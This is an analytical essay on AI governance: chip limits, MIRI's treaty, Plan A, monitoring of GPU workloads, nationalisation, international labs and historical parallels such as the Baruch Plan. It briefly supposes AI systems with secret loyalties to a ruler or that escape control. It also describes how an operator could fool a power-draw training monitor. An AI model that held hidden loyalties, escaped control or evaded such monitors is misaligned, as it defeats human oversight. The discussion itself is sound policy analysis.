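Caplan doubted that one country could conquer the world with a technological breakthrough. In his exchange with Bostrom, he argued that modern communications would let other countries copy the breakthrough before its inventor could use the lead. Leading AI developers are only months apart, which supports his view. But if AI can do AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into a much larger one.

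Relying on competition to prevent lock-in also has a problem. If AI capabilities spread quickly, no company or government is likely to dominate, but more people will have access to systems that could help them make weapons. This strengthens Bostrom's argument for mass surveillance. Opponents of controls need to show that many competing groups could have very powerful AI without one of them causing a catastrophe.

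Besides showing that a race is dangerous, supporters of controls have to defend a particular measure and say who would control the AI that remains, because the risk of lock-in depends on both. If the chance of lock-in is already 8% without controls, the same as with them in the example, then controls lower the risk of extinction by six points and add no risk of lock-in. But a single government project with a monopoly on advanced AI would have the loyal systems and exclusive access that make a coup possible, so it could easily push the chance of lock-in well above 8%. Inspections for secret loyalties might lower that chance.

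Carlsmith thinks it is quite unclear whether restraint would, on balance, make power more or less concentrated. Restraint could give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances before AI becomes more powerful. Countries that don't fear losing control of AI might still accept limits to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. But a pause could also let authoritarian countries catch up with democracies. He is especially wary of plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI-powered military dominance to enforce the rules.

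He suggests spreading oversight across several independent bodies, requiring transparency and giving the controls an expiry date. These safeguards work best while governments still depend on people who can refuse an illegal order. If a ruler's army consists of AI systems that obey only that ruler, a law ending the controls after five years won't remove the ruler from power.

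## How much control would limits on AI chips give to governments?

Limits on AI chips would give governments a lot of power over the companies that make the chips and run large data centres, but little direct power over someone who owns a laptop. If nearly all AI runs in buildings that governments inspect, however, they could also gain the means to monitor or switch off everyone else's use of it. How close they come to that depends on how the limits are designed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI, including much of the research. Plan A would allow development to continue under joint American and Chinese supervision, but would delay superintelligence to 2040 and spread the technology among many companies.

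### Why governments would start with chips

AI developers need algorithms, data and computing power. Unlike algorithms and data, the chips that provide computing power can't simply be copied. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the usual reasons for focusing on computing power: advanced AI requires it, outsiders can measure it, and a few companies supply most of it.

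Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who wrote small parts of Plan A, describes the supply chain for AI chips in *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Only a few companies can design the chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. The few factories that can make them are owned by firms such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Most of the chips end up in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide because each uses as much electricity as a power plant produces. Nvidia's H100, which costs around $40,000, has become a common unit for measuring computing power.

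Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat high-end chips like the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, and to know where every chip is. Thedavidsj's objection to the uranium comparison applies here, since an inspector can't tell from a chip's location whether it is running a customer service assistant or training a dangerous model. Checking what the chips are doing is much more intrusive than keeping a register of them, which reveals little about anyone except the chips' owners.

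### A treaty to stop superintelligence

In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight H100 chips without international monitoring. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. In November 2025, the institute's researchers published a draft treaty that raised the limit to 16 chips, worth about $500,000.

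The treaty would work like this:

1. The United States and China lead a coalition of countries that ban the training of any model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
2. Owners move their AI chips into a smaller number of declared data centres. Any other site can hold at most 16 H100s or their equivalent.
3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to these data centres, and check that the chips there do only permitted work, such as running existing models.
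4. Member countries ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to enforce.

Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take four years to reach the treaty's limit on training. Outsiders estimated that the largest models of 2025 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which would take the same chips almost 2,000 years. The institute set the limit so low because it expects better algorithms to make each chip more dangerous, though the limit looks too strict given that models of that size haven't caused a catastrophe.

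The research ban would extend government control the furthest, because it would apply even to people who own no chips. A mathematician with a new idea for a learning algorithm is harder to find than a data centre. To enforce the ban, governments would have to find out what researchers were working on, by interviewing them, protecting informers or spying. The draft acknowledges that its treaty would open some routes to authoritarian rule, but says the present race opens more. It also acknowledges that the treaty would give up useful AI, end America's lead and hurt the industry.

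### A deal to continue under supervision

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out Plan A in *AI 2040* as a story about the years up to 2040. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that anyone will adopt it. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, both countries declare their computing power, then everyone pauses the training of new models, and after long negotiations training resumes under joint rules.

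Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, also by Alexander, lists the rules for chips:

- Chip factories register with their government and accept inspections.
- Buyers also register and accept inspections, and need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres register and have to be very secure against cyberattack.
- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China stop their work at any time. Until that software exists, the countries would use cruder switches.
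- Any data centre that trains AI publishes basic facts about its work, such as the size of its training runs, and proves that it is running the code it claims to run.

The two governments would also set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it together. Existing companies would continue to train models and sell access to them. After 2030, the governments would stop large companies from releasing new open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw a model or add safeguards to it once others have downloaded it. In return, companies would have to publish the research behind their models, so that any company with enough chips could build something similar.

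The two designs compare as follows:

| | The institute's treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | Inspectors from the coalition, backed by members' own intelligence | American and Chinese auditors in each other's data centres and in chip factories |
| Who can halt the work? | The coalition, which bans large training runs from the start | Either the United States or China, at any moment |
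| Who is exempt? | Owners of up to 16 H100s, and people using existing models | Owners of phones and ordinary computers, and people who already have open-weight models |
| What happens to research? | Members ban the dangerous kind | Companies have to publish it |

The institute's treaty would forbid more, but Plan A would leave governments with more decisions to make. The treaty's ban on training above 10²⁴ operations would require little judgement once in force. Under Plan A, officials would have to decide repeatedly whether AI is safe enough to raise the ceiling, and someone would stand to make a lot of money from each decision. The plan also doesn't say how the United States and China would settle a disagreement about whether a particular training method is too dangerous. In the story, countries argue about such cases, and the more powerful ones have more influence. Other countries get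 a share of the benefits and some say, but no vote.

### Could inspectors find nearly all the chips?

Plan A estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. They would start with the giant data centres and then follow the sales records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander explains that the aim is a deal that is safe to sign even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can.

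Sales records don't help governments track smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. American officials have hidden trackers in some shipments, according to BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*, but buyers have learned to look for them.

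This makes the 98.5% estimate look optimistic for a deal signed today, though less so for one signed in 2029. Plan A's story assumes that the world will by then have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s. All the chips smuggled by 2025 would be only about 0.3% of that, and many would have worn out. Still, if inspectors missed 1.5% of the 200 million, they would miss the equivalent of 3 million H100s, more than China's entire stock in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate.

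Inspectors could start counting chips in person immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that this needs no new technology, only permission to enter the building. Chips could also report their own location without an inspector visiting. Nvidia has a tool that does this, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is often enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

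Checking what the chips are doing is harder, although one recent experiment suggests that inspectors might not need to read anyone's data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor around the power supply of an AI chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Software learned the patterns of current produced by the permitted activities, which were idling and answering users' requests. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training a model, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways. When the operator alternated between training and permitted work, the software caught all 188 attempts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

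Kimpson also found a serious weakness. An operator who secretly trains a model while the software is learning what normal work looks like can later train models without setting off an alarm, so inspectors would have to supervise that learning period closely. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but 100,000 chips with the same rate would produce more than 11,000 an hour, and each could give an inspector a reason to look more closely at private work.

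None of this equipment is ready for use across whole countries. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would make a deal easier to check, and cheaper because the data centres could reopen. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, study a simpler method in which companies log how they use their chips and auditors check the logs. They argue that the basic version would fail if companies had a strong reason to cheat, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

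### Is this a surveillance state?

Alexander argues that most of Plan A's chip rules are ordinary industrial regulation, in reply to the many readers who called the plan Orwellian or a global panopticon. He compares them with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers also have to register, accept inspections and keep their stock secure. Pharmacies even have to record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can read. These rules annoy doctors and patients a great deal and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14 and hardly anyone thinks the rules have created a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and their owners are larger.

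His second comparison is with rules that already apply to chips. By Alexander's account, the Trump administration introduced several in January 2026, six months before Plan A appeared, and almost nobody complained. Chipmakers had to identify their customers, much as banks do, and make sure those customers identified their own customers. They also had to certify that the chips would be physically secure, and that customers had promised to tell the American government if they disclosed the weights of models trained on the chips. An outside laboratory had to check that the chips were no more powerful than their makers reported.

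These rules show that governments can impose detailed paperwork on chipmakers without much effect on the public. But Alexander says they were part of a scheme to sell some chips to China. A condition on sales to a rival is a weak precedent for inspecting every large data centre at home, and an even weaker one for letting that rival inspect them. The comparison with Xanax is limited in a similar way, because drug regulators can't make pills people already have stop working.

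Plan A argues that people wouldn't need a licence for a laptop, because ordinary devices are very bad at training AI. It estimates that somebody would have to link 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time). Nobody could do that in secret. According to Alexander, the largest successful training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1% of a frontier model's scale, and even that used specialised AI chips. In case the production of consumer devices is ever on course to double, the plan suggests selling a limited number of permits for them, or redesigning their chips so that they can't train AI.

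Alexander estimates that the chip industry is now near the middle of American industries in how heavily governments regulate it, and that the rules would move it to the 95th percentile. This is a guess that combines his own estimate with those of a chip expert and an AI model, and the three differed a lot. He also expects chip prices to rise by a few per cent. Under the decision rule, these count as containment costs, and they look modest compared with the sums at stake in AI.

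The stronger form of the surveillance objection is that governments could see what people ask AI to do. Plan A predicts that most of the economy will run on AI, and nearly all of that AI would run in monitored data centres. The monitoring equipment could give governments physical access to unencrypted conversations, business plans and political strategy. At present, a government that wants a user's records generally has to demand them from a company, which can object in court. A government with its own equipment in the data centre would have much less need to go through the company.

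The plan does protect some private use. It calls for "zero data retention" for consumers, meaning that companies don't keep what users type. Alexander points out that many people have less privacy than this now. Months before a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. But the plan guarantees this privacy for only a tiny fraction of the computing power that it would eventually allow. Either government could also end the privacy rules and leave the rest of the deal intact. The plan gives the other government no way to punish this, although each could retaliate if the other broke the limits on training.

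### The ban on open-weight models

Banning new open-weight models would remove the main way to avoid this monitoring. Someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't have to trust a company or a government with what they type, and a small business can run one on servers rented from a provider that competes on privacy. Few people do this now. Supporters of encryption make the related argument that when many people use it, those who need it don't stand out.

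Alexander calls the ban on open-weight models a real loss of freedom but thinks it might change little. These models already cost more than $100 million to train, and if a frontier model costs $10 billion by 2030, companies may stop giving theirs away anyway. Most open-weight models come from China, whose government could also stop their release. Enforcing the ban would not require searching anyone's computer, because it would apply only to companies that train new models.

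Plan A tries to make up for the ban by requiring companies to publish their algorithms. A government that wanted to censor AI would then have to stop many companies in several countries, instead of just one or two companies. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power.

Alexander is less confident than they are. He concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and leave out the parts that spread it, such as publishing algorithms. Such a government could also order foreign companies to block its citizens, and he expects every company to obey.

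The most damaging point against Plan A is that governments find some parts of it much more attractive than others. Chip registers, halting switches and an open-weight ban all give officials something they may want, while shared algorithms and private conversations mostly benefit other people. Because the plan works only as a package, it needs some way to stop governments from adopting only the parts they want. Legislators could, for example, make the halting powers expire automatically if companies stop publishing their research, but Plan A relies more on public awareness and competition between countries.

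Kokotajlo has said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the open-weight ban and with far more private use of AI. He accepts that open-weight models would probably let terrorists engineer pandemics at some point, but hopes better defences would prevent the worst outcomes. If he is right, governments could drop the part of the plan that most limits people's choices and keep the part that lets the United States and China check on each other.

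### How better algorithms tighten the limits

Any fixed limit on chips gets weaker as algorithms improve, and a short formula shows how quickly. Suppose that a leading developer stops, while a group with a fraction s of its computing power carries on. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of g each year, the smaller group catches up after

ln(1/s) / ln(g) years

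The 2024 estimate that Carlsmith cites, in which the requirement halves every eight months, makes g about 2.8. In December 2025 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were improving about sixfold a year. The difference matters a lot:

| Smaller group's share of the leader's computing power | Catches up if the requirement halves every eight months | Catches up if it falls sixfold a year |
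|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 1.5% | 4.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.1% | 6.6 years | 3.9 years |

The middle row uses the share of chips that Plan A's inspectors might miss. Plan A estimates that a secret project with those chips would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It puts the chance that one would build AI as good as the best human experts, undetected, before 2040 at only about 10%. These estimates are more reassuring than the table partly because legal developers would keep improving too, so a secret project would have to make more progress to overtake them. Researchers also need a lot of computing power to test new algorithms, and a secret project wouldn't have it. The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at their usual speed, so it shows roughly how fast things could go wrong if a pause failed to slow research.

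The institute's limit of 16 chips has the same problem. In 2025 those chips would have needed about 2,000 years to train one of the largest models. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model halves every eight months, the same chips could do it in one year by about 2033. If it falls sixfold a year, they could do it by early 2030. The coalition would then have to lower the limit, and before long it would be inspecting people who own one powerful computer.

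More efficient training would also make phones and laptops matter sooner. At current rates, the computing power of the world's consumer devices would double by the mid-2030s, when Plan A says new restrictions might become necessary. But halving the computing power needed to train a model has the same effect as doubling the number of devices, and by the 2024 estimate this happens every eight months. If the devices needed for a model of today's standard fell from 5–10% of the world's total to 0.5–1%, a government might be able to assemble them without anyone noticing. That would take about 2.2 years at the eight-month rate and 1.3 years at the faster one.

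Governments that want the limits to last therefore have to slow research on algorithms, extend the limits to more and more owners, or finish what they need to do before the limits fail. The institute's treaty relies on slowing research. Plan A relies mostly on finishing in time, and Alexander says that completely stopping progress in chips and algorithms might take measures that look authoritarian. Plan A also aims for most improvement to come from additional chips, which inspectors can count, rather than better algorithms.

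Publishing all research works against this aim because it gives every new idea to anyone with a secret data centre, though it also keeps any single company from pulling far ahead. Publication may discourage companies from investing in new algorithms, since rivals can copy them at once. But Romeo Dean, a co-author, has acknowledged that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators.

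Some readers of the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that regulators could manage it. In one reader's scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method. American officials, short of staff and busy with complaints about biased models, take months to notice that the method might be dangerous, and by then everyone has copied it. This reader would rather destroy the chip factories and their equipment, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. Kokotajlo replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then have a much bigger advantage, because nobody else would have powerful AI.

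Another reader wanted governments to restrict the teaching and publication of advanced AI research, as they have for some military technology. Kokotajlo objected that this would restrict speech and make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Destroying factories would cost far more than restricting publication, but once the factories were gone, governments would have much less reason to watch what researchers say to each other.

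### Would the deal hold?

Kokotajlo and his coauthors don't expect anyone to adopt Plan A soon. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually put its chance of happening at 3% to 15%. They also estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years of being made. They have kept promoting it, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to Timewell (2026).

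Friedman argues that the proposal explains how the United States and China could check on each other but not why both would want the deal. China would gain American algorithms and time to catch up, which would make the deal unacceptable to Washington. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like a way to keep China down. Carlsmith's stag hunt has the same weakness, since a country that cares enough about leading will race even if its rival goes slowly. Friedman also doubts that any inspection system can work without trust. Each government would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware, and the people who decide what counts as a violation.

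Arms control gives some support to both sides. The United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons under the START treaties for decades, although they distrusted each other. But Russia suspended the last of these treaties in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after barely two years. Alexander uses these cases to explain why Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two.

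If the deal collapsed, the world could end up worse off than if nobody had made it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the countries would have accumulated huge numbers of chips under the deal, so a race that began after it collapsed would be much faster. This matters little to someone who thinks the present race is almost certain to kill everyone, but a lot to someone who puts that risk at 10%.

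Pessimists about AI should be much more willing to accept a fragile deal than people who think the danger is moderate. In an invented example, a deal has a 48% chance of collapsing into a race. If the risk of extinction is 10% without a deal and 2% with one that lasts, the deal lowers the overall risk only if the risk in that later race is below about 19%. If those risks are instead 50% and 10%, the deal lowers the overall risk as long as the risk in the later race is below about 93%.

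Plan A aims to prevent an AI race between the US and China through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would keep data centres where the other could destroy them, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, both would lose the chips they needed to race. Friedman objects that this could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, or on a false alarm, before it lost its own data centres. The warning signs would also be much less clear than a missile launch, since experts might disagree about whether a training run was dangerous. And once most of a country's economy depends on AI, a rival that can shut down its data centres can threaten to do so in a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

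## What would national or international control of AI research do to the balance of power?

Government control of AI research would move power from companies to governments, and could also move it from one country to another. How dangerous this is depends largely on whether the officials who judge the safety of advanced AI also get to use it. The three main arrangements differ on this point:

| | Who builds the most advanced AI? | Who decides whether it is safe? | Who could stop an abuse of power? |
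|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Competing companies | An agency that builds no AI | Courts, legislators and the companies |
| National project | One government | The same government | Courts, legislators and rival countries |
| International project | One organisation with many member countries | The same organisation | Member countries, if they are strong enough |

### A regulator that builds nothing

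The regulator would work like the aviation authority in Carlsmith's comparison. In his version, a company that wants to take a potentially dangerous step first writes a safety case, a detailed argument that the step won't cause a catastrophe. The agency's staff read it, including any trade secrets, which they keep from competitors. If they approve, the company goes ahead and keeps control of the resulting system. Companies don't have to merge or share their methods with each other.

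Such an agency could still abuse its position, for instance by delaying a company whose owner had criticised the president. But its officials couldn't use advanced AI to seize the country, because they wouldn't have any. And governments already hold this kind of power over drugs, aircraft and much else, so Carlsmith worries about it much less than about a merger of AI projects.

Aviation also shows how the arrangement can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people. An AI regulator might depend even more on AI companies, since they employ most of the people who understand the systems. Military AI could also fall outside the regulator's authority, just as civil aviation officials don't certify fighter jets. A government could then hold companies to strict limits while building powerful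 military AI.

### A national project

Under a national project, the government would both develop AI and oversee its development. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to win a race to AI at least as capable as humans, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what such a project would involve, from guarding data centres and vetting staff to controlling the AI and setting up a chain of command.

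Supporters argue that a government could protect the technology from foreign spies better than companies can. Merging the American companies would also end the race between them and pool their chips. If four companies of equal size merged, the project would have four times the compute of any one of them. That is equivalent to 16 months of progress in algorithms if the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, or about nine months if it falls sixfold a year. The government could use this lead for safety testing or to get further ahead of everyone else. China could cancel much of the lead by merging its own companies.

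Some Americans want public ownership of AI companies mainly to take power away from their current owners. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes it only if the two companies fail financially. The companies' research would move to national laboratories under congressional oversight, and their data centres would become something like water utilities, with local or regional owners. This would spread control more widely than a new Manhattan Project, because different bodies would run the research and the computers, and other private labs could keep operating. But Schneier and Sanders call human-level AI a fanciful goal, so they offer no safeguards against officials using very powerful AI to take over.

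The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to nationalise AI companies without waiting for them to fail. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't hold. Some readers thought this meant a bailout, and three days later *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) suggested token compensation for the owners of $20 and bus fare. Ackerman also objects that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Nationalisation could make that worse, because the same state would own the AI, unless Congress denied the army and intelligence agencies access to it.

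The US government has so far discussed public stakes in AI companies, a much smaller step than taking control of AI research. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump was planning to meet AI companies about giving the public a share in them. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half, and neither plan had a legal mechanism. In July, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. That stake would be worth about $42 billion at a valuation of $850 billion, but it would give the government little control.

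A 50% stake in OpenAI could give a government a lot of control over the company, but also a conflict of interest, because the government would lose money if its regulator stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress passed a law in 1974 to split it up.

A government can also direct a company without owning it, through contracts, security rules and threats. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalisation" can confuse as much as it clarifies. It begins with the Department of War's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026 over military uses of AI. A series of such disputes could give a government many of the powers of a national project without Congress voting to create one.

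Adam Thierer makes the free-market case against nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He expects licences and reviews to replace competition, established firms to become a regulated monopoly, and political favours to decide who prospers. Much of this applies to a strict regulator too, but competing companies can expose each other's failures, whereas a single project has no rival to be compared with. Several readers of Schneier and Sanders's essay objected more simply that they didn't trust the current administration to use the technology for the public good, and one didn't trust any government with it.

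These arguments are mostly about power within the United States. A national project would also alarm other countries, which would see a government gathering its best scientists and most of its chips to build something that might let it dominate them.

### Why rival countries can't easily share a regulator

Companies can show their secrets to a national regulator because it doesn't compete with them. No institution is similarly neutral between the United States and China, so neither is likely to trust an outside body with its methods. Carlsmith adds that secret projects running on chips that inspectors had missed could use any leaked methods, so each approval of a new system would help cheaters catch up.

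Inspection is much easier when inspectors only have to count things. Under New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. A ban on large training runs could work similarly, with inspectors counting chips and checking roughly what they are doing. If a treaty instead let AI development continue, someone would have to judge whether the next system is safe, which takes far more knowledge of how it works.

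Countries could avoid this problem by sharing their methods with each other, as Plan A proposes, but the leading country would lose its advantage in algorithms. They could approve no systems, but then nobody would get the benefits of safe ones, and Carlsmith doubts that a complete halt could last for decades. Or one coalition could approve its own systems and forbid its rivals to build any. That would avoid the leaks but give the coalition enormous power over everyone else.

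AI might eventually help. Both governments could agree on an AI examiner that reads the secret material, answers only yes or no, and is then wiped, but they would first have to agree that neither had tampered with it.

### One laboratory for the world

A single international laboratory would need no neutral examiner, because there would be no competing projects to examine. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the best-known proposal for such a laboratory in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits.

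A companion proposal, Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, divided AI development into three levels:

- Small projects would carry on as before.
- Companies with larger projects would have to convince a regulator that the risk was acceptably low. MAGIC would certify the regulators.
- Only MAGIC could train a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations, which Miotti described as around the size of ChatGPT.

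The laboratory would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and move on to more capable systems only when its researchers could show that the current ones were safe. It would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, and a ban on similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested putting it in a neutral country such as Singapore. Governments would also build a "kill switch" and practise using it, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

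Hausenloy and colleagues accepted that their proposed central laboratory might find safety solutions more slowly than many independent ones, and suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They also accepted that security might require limiting the most sensitive research to a few countries, even if many joined the ban. Miotti conceded that AI experts don't yet know how to show that a powerful system is safe.

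MAGIC could itself concentrate power. It would set the size above which only it could run AI projects, and it would have to lower that limit as algorithms improved, so its monopoly would keep growing. Its members would have to stop it from abusing that monopoly, but the countries best placed to do this, those with access to the research, would also gain the most from abuse. Countries without that access would have promised not to build advanced AI of their own.

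Miotti hoped that governments would see a draft treaty six months after the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and that most of the major AI powers would sign within a year, but neither happened. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made voluntary safety promises, an approach Miotti had already called inadequate. By 2025 the largest training runs were about 500 times the proposed limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty revived the limit of 10²⁴ that year, but without a joint laboratory. The main obstacle turned out to be getting governments to agree, a question the MAGIC proposal had deliberately left aside.

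### The Baruch Plan

Governments have seriously discussed international ownership of a dangerous technology once before. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a group of American advisers that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer looked for a way to prevent an arms race and decided that inspection alone wouldn't work. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended, and a government could take over the plants in its country whenever it liked.

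The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own or run everything dangerous, meaning uranium mines, enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries could still do safer work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. Finding a national enrichment plant would then immediately prove that its owner was cheating, whatever excuse the owner gave. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if the agreement collapsed and countries seized the plants on their soil, none would have a decisive head start. Plan A's proposal to place data centres where rivals can destroy them has a similar purpose.

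Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The advisers had avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations and said that no country could veto it, according to OSTI's *international control*, an American government history. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would simply ban atomic weapons.

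The two governments disagreed over who should give up their advantage first. The United States promised to eliminate its bombs once the authority could ensure that nobody else was able to build one, as Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs abolished before any authority existed, and argued that negotiations couldn't be fair while one side had them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Under the American timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its research while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet timetable required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing, although the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb.

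The other main dispute was over the veto. Gromyko complained that Baruch's proposal undermined the principle that the five great powers must agree before the Security Council acts, according to reporting collected in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. When the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted on the plan at the end of December, ten of its twelve members supported it, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. So without a veto, the Soviet Union could have expected to lose most votes on whether it had broken the rules. Its veto also allowed it to stop the plan in the Security Council.

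Stalin was more flexible about inspections than his public position suggested, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from his personal archive. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the government looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. But the great powers would have kept their vetoes in that system.

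Better terms probably wouldn't have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. The United States kept producing uranium and weapons throughout the talks, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, which did some of the work. It also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that President Truman wouldn't give up his either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

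Distrust was a bigger obstacle than cost, as it later was to nuclear disarmament. Each government feared what the other could do with an advantage.

Later agreements required much less. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them, and the non-proliferation treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their bombs.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

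Some differences make an agreement on AI easier than one on atomic weapons. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so no country would have to destroy a weapon that its rival lacks. An atomic bomb is mainly a danger to other people, whereas a superintelligence that escapes control could kill its builders. Stalin could reasonably expect a bomb to protect him, but a leader who believes nobody can control superintelligence has no such reason to build one. A leader who doesn't believe this is in much the same position as Stalin. Satellites can also now find large data centres, whereas in 1946 the West could see very little of what happened inside the Soviet Union.

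Other differences make AI research harder to control than atomic research. Governments already controlled atomic research in 1946, but private investors own most AI companies and expect a return. As thedavidsj argued, AI chips also have far more legitimate uses than uranium. Algorithms can't be controlled through mining and storage, as uranium can. For research on algorithms, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be a better comparison. It had no effective way to check compliance, and Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

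In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, the largest lead possible, and Stalin decided to catch up instead of signing an agreement. This is some evidence against the claim in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) that talks with China about AI safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls that could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues, plausibly, that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly.

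A lead probably helps only if the other side thinks it can't catch up. The Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb about three years after Baruch's speech, with help from spies. Anthropic believes chip controls can create a lead that China wouldn't expect to close, and cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors.

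### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might restrain each other without any shared institution. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which they present as a counterpart to nuclear deterrence. If one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with a secret cyberattack that ruins a training run, and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. Since every government knows this could happen, none should think the attempt worthwhile.

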